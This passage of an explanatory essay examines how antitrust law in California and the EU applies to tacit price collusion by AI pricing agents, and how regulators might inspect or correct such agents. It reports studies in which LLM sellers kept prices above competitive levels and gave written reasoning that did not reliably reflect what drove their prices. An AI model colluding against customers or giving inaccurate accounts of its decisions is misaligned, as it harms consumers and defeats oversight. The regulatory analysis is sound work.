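The rule on agreements adds little against tacit schemes because someone still has to prove an agreement, which the rule on coercion doesn't require. Courts have yet to define coercion, but a legislative committee described it as imposing negative consequences on a user who refuses the recommended price. A service that cut off landlords for charging less than it recommended would probably be coercing them. If an AI model gave two sellers the same advice and they were free to ignore it, that probably wouldn't be coercion, so the feedback loop that Cao and Hu describe could operate without breaking either rule.

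AB 325 may matter more for how cases begin. A plaintiff in California now has to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs may therefore get far enough to demand a firm's documents. Cleary Gottlieb points out that it is unclear how far the new standard departs from federal practice. Corporations that break the law face criminal fines of up to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. State and local prosecutors can also seek civil penalties of up to $1 million.

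The broad definition of a common algorithm doesn't expressly exempt public data, so it could cover a general-purpose AI model that two hotels use to read each other's advertised rates. Many rivals will share a provider. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (the French competition authority) in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If sellers chose providers independently and in proportion to market share, two sellers would share a provider at least 24% of the time, and at least two out of four sellers would share one 83% of the time. But that market includes far more than pricing, and customers of one provider may use different models.

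Sharing a provider isn't illegal in itself, but a small hotel still has to find out whether its competitors use the same tool and what the tool does with their data, and the vendor may not want to say. Some hotels will give up tools that would have helped them undercut a larger rival. The rule doesn't cover a firm that builds its own algorithm and feeds it only its own data, so it favours firms large enough to do that.

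### What European law can do without an agreement

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so enforcers can act on an exchange of sensitive information without showing that the firms agreed on anything. The article doesn't cover firms that only react to each other's public prices. According to Lexgo's legal commentary *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier*, purely parallel conduct is lawful in itself, but the line between it and illegal signalling is hard to draw.

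Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. In guidelines from September 2026, the European Commission (2026) confirms that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination without any agreement. The Commission would have to show that:

- the firms can easily arrive at a common understanding, for example around a focal point or a market leader;
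- each can see whether the others are keeping to it;
- a firm that deviated would face a credible response;
- outside competitors and customers can't upset the arrangement.

The European Commission admits it has rarely used Article 102 in this way, but expects algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind. It thinks algorithms from platforms or other third parties could help even very different firms coordinate, and that AI could let firms monitor rivals in markets that used to be hard to observe.

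The third condition fits some AI sellers badly. The Commission doesn't have to prove that any firm threatened or punished another, since the prospect of a return to normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent. But Tran and Yu's trading programs kept their profits high even though one could have gained by deviating and the other wouldn't have reacted. If nobody stands to lose by deviating, there is no deterrent, and the sellers would escape a finding of collective dominance however much they overcharged.

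Even a finding of dominance doesn't make the overcharge illegal. Firms may lawfully hold a dominant position, and the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts competitors out. Two silent sellers could be penalized for jointly driving out a discounter, but under these guidelines they could not be fined just for matching each other at $100. Article 102 also covers excessive prices as a separate form of abuse, but there an authority faces Posner's problem of deciding what the price should have been.

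This route therefore mainly helps protect outsiders who might undercut a tacit scheme. It also creates uncertainty for lawful sellers. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition, and a firm could acquire that responsibility because of how its market works, even if all it has done is watch its rivals. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* gives 9 September 2026 as the publication date and says the guidelines apply 30 days later, so no case has yet tested them.

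Authorities can also act before any scheme exists, by blocking mergers. The Commission uses a similar concept of collective dominance when it reviews them. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, silent pairs kept prices far higher than silent groups of four did. Blocking a merger that would leave only two sellers could therefore prevent much of the tacit overcharge without proof of wrongdoing, though the companies would lose any savings the merger would have brought. The benefit is less certain with AI sellers. Lee and Park's trios of Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned much less than pairs of the same model, but Lee's four copies of Claude still captured most of a monopolist's extra profit.

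### Inspecting and correcting AI sellers

Firms that use AI agents could be required to open them to inspection. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that firms disclose the instructions they give their pricing agents and test different wordings in simulated markets before using them. In the paper's own small test, two Google Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. When their instructions stressed efficiency, the agents had divided the products between them after two rounds, and when they were told to attack the competitor, they had partly done so after five. Each version ran for only ten rounds, so the difference in speed means little. But the instructions about efficiency would have looked innocent to an inspector, as would the sentence about profitability that raised prices in Fish and colleagues' study. Simulations therefore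 seem more useful than disclosure alone, although firms would have to share confidential instructions and pay for the tests.

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning, and an agent that wrote about keeping prices high might seem to be confessing. Lee and Park tested whether this reasoning reveals collusion by comparing what agents wrote with how they priced. They found no significant relationship between how accurately a model described the influences on its prices and how much it colluded. GPT-5's account was the most accurate, yet it still charged more than the competitive price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and wrote openly about cooperating, but in markets with two sellers its account of what drove its prices was among the less accurate. Lee and Park conclude that authorities have to audit prices and can't rely on written reasoning alone. Reading the reasoning may still help in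 some cases, since an inspector would have learned something from Sonnet's notes.

An inspector could also intervene while the agents are setting prices. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 conference paper by Anto and Vazquez, compared a regulator that only logged what the agents did with one that could ask for a single revision and one that could veto a price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. The request for a revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, pushing its price below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept charging more than the competitive price under all three. On average the veto lowered prices about twice as much as the revision did, but it would not be the best method for some models. An authority would also have to test again whenever a firm changed models, and a veto on every price comes close to the price regulation that Posner wanted judges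 to avoid.

Garra measured what happens when the regulator changes the sellers' profits instead. The table shows results for the instructions that had produced the highest prices, with seven runs of each version.

| Intervention | Average price | Strength | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction for expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
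| Added seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed more than half of the overcharge in this test. Other attempts to instruct agents produced results from no reduction in collusion to prices barely above cost, so the warning's effect may not carry over to other models. Adding a seller lowered prices the most, partly because any extra seller takes customers from the others. To copy this, an authority would have to run a shop at random prices. The original sellers also ended up below the competitive level, where lawful firms might leave the market.

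Expected damages look like the most practical of the three. The agents didn't know the rule and only saw their profits shrink after they had overcharged, so the method needs no agreement, confession or cooperation from the model. Kaplow favours a similar approach for human sellers, holding firms liable for collusive prices however they came about.

The deduction would also penalize some lawful sellers. In Garra's test, agents with the more competitive instructions priced 2.8% below the competitive level on average and still lost 1.6% of their profit to the deduction, presumably because it also counted the times when their prices had been higher. Garra could calculate the competitive price, which was 1.47, but an authority might have to estimate it. If it estimated 1.40, an error of about 5%, it would measure a strength of 0.13 for two sellers pricing at the competitive level, which is higher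 than the strength for Garra's colluding agents after the deduction had corrected their pricing.
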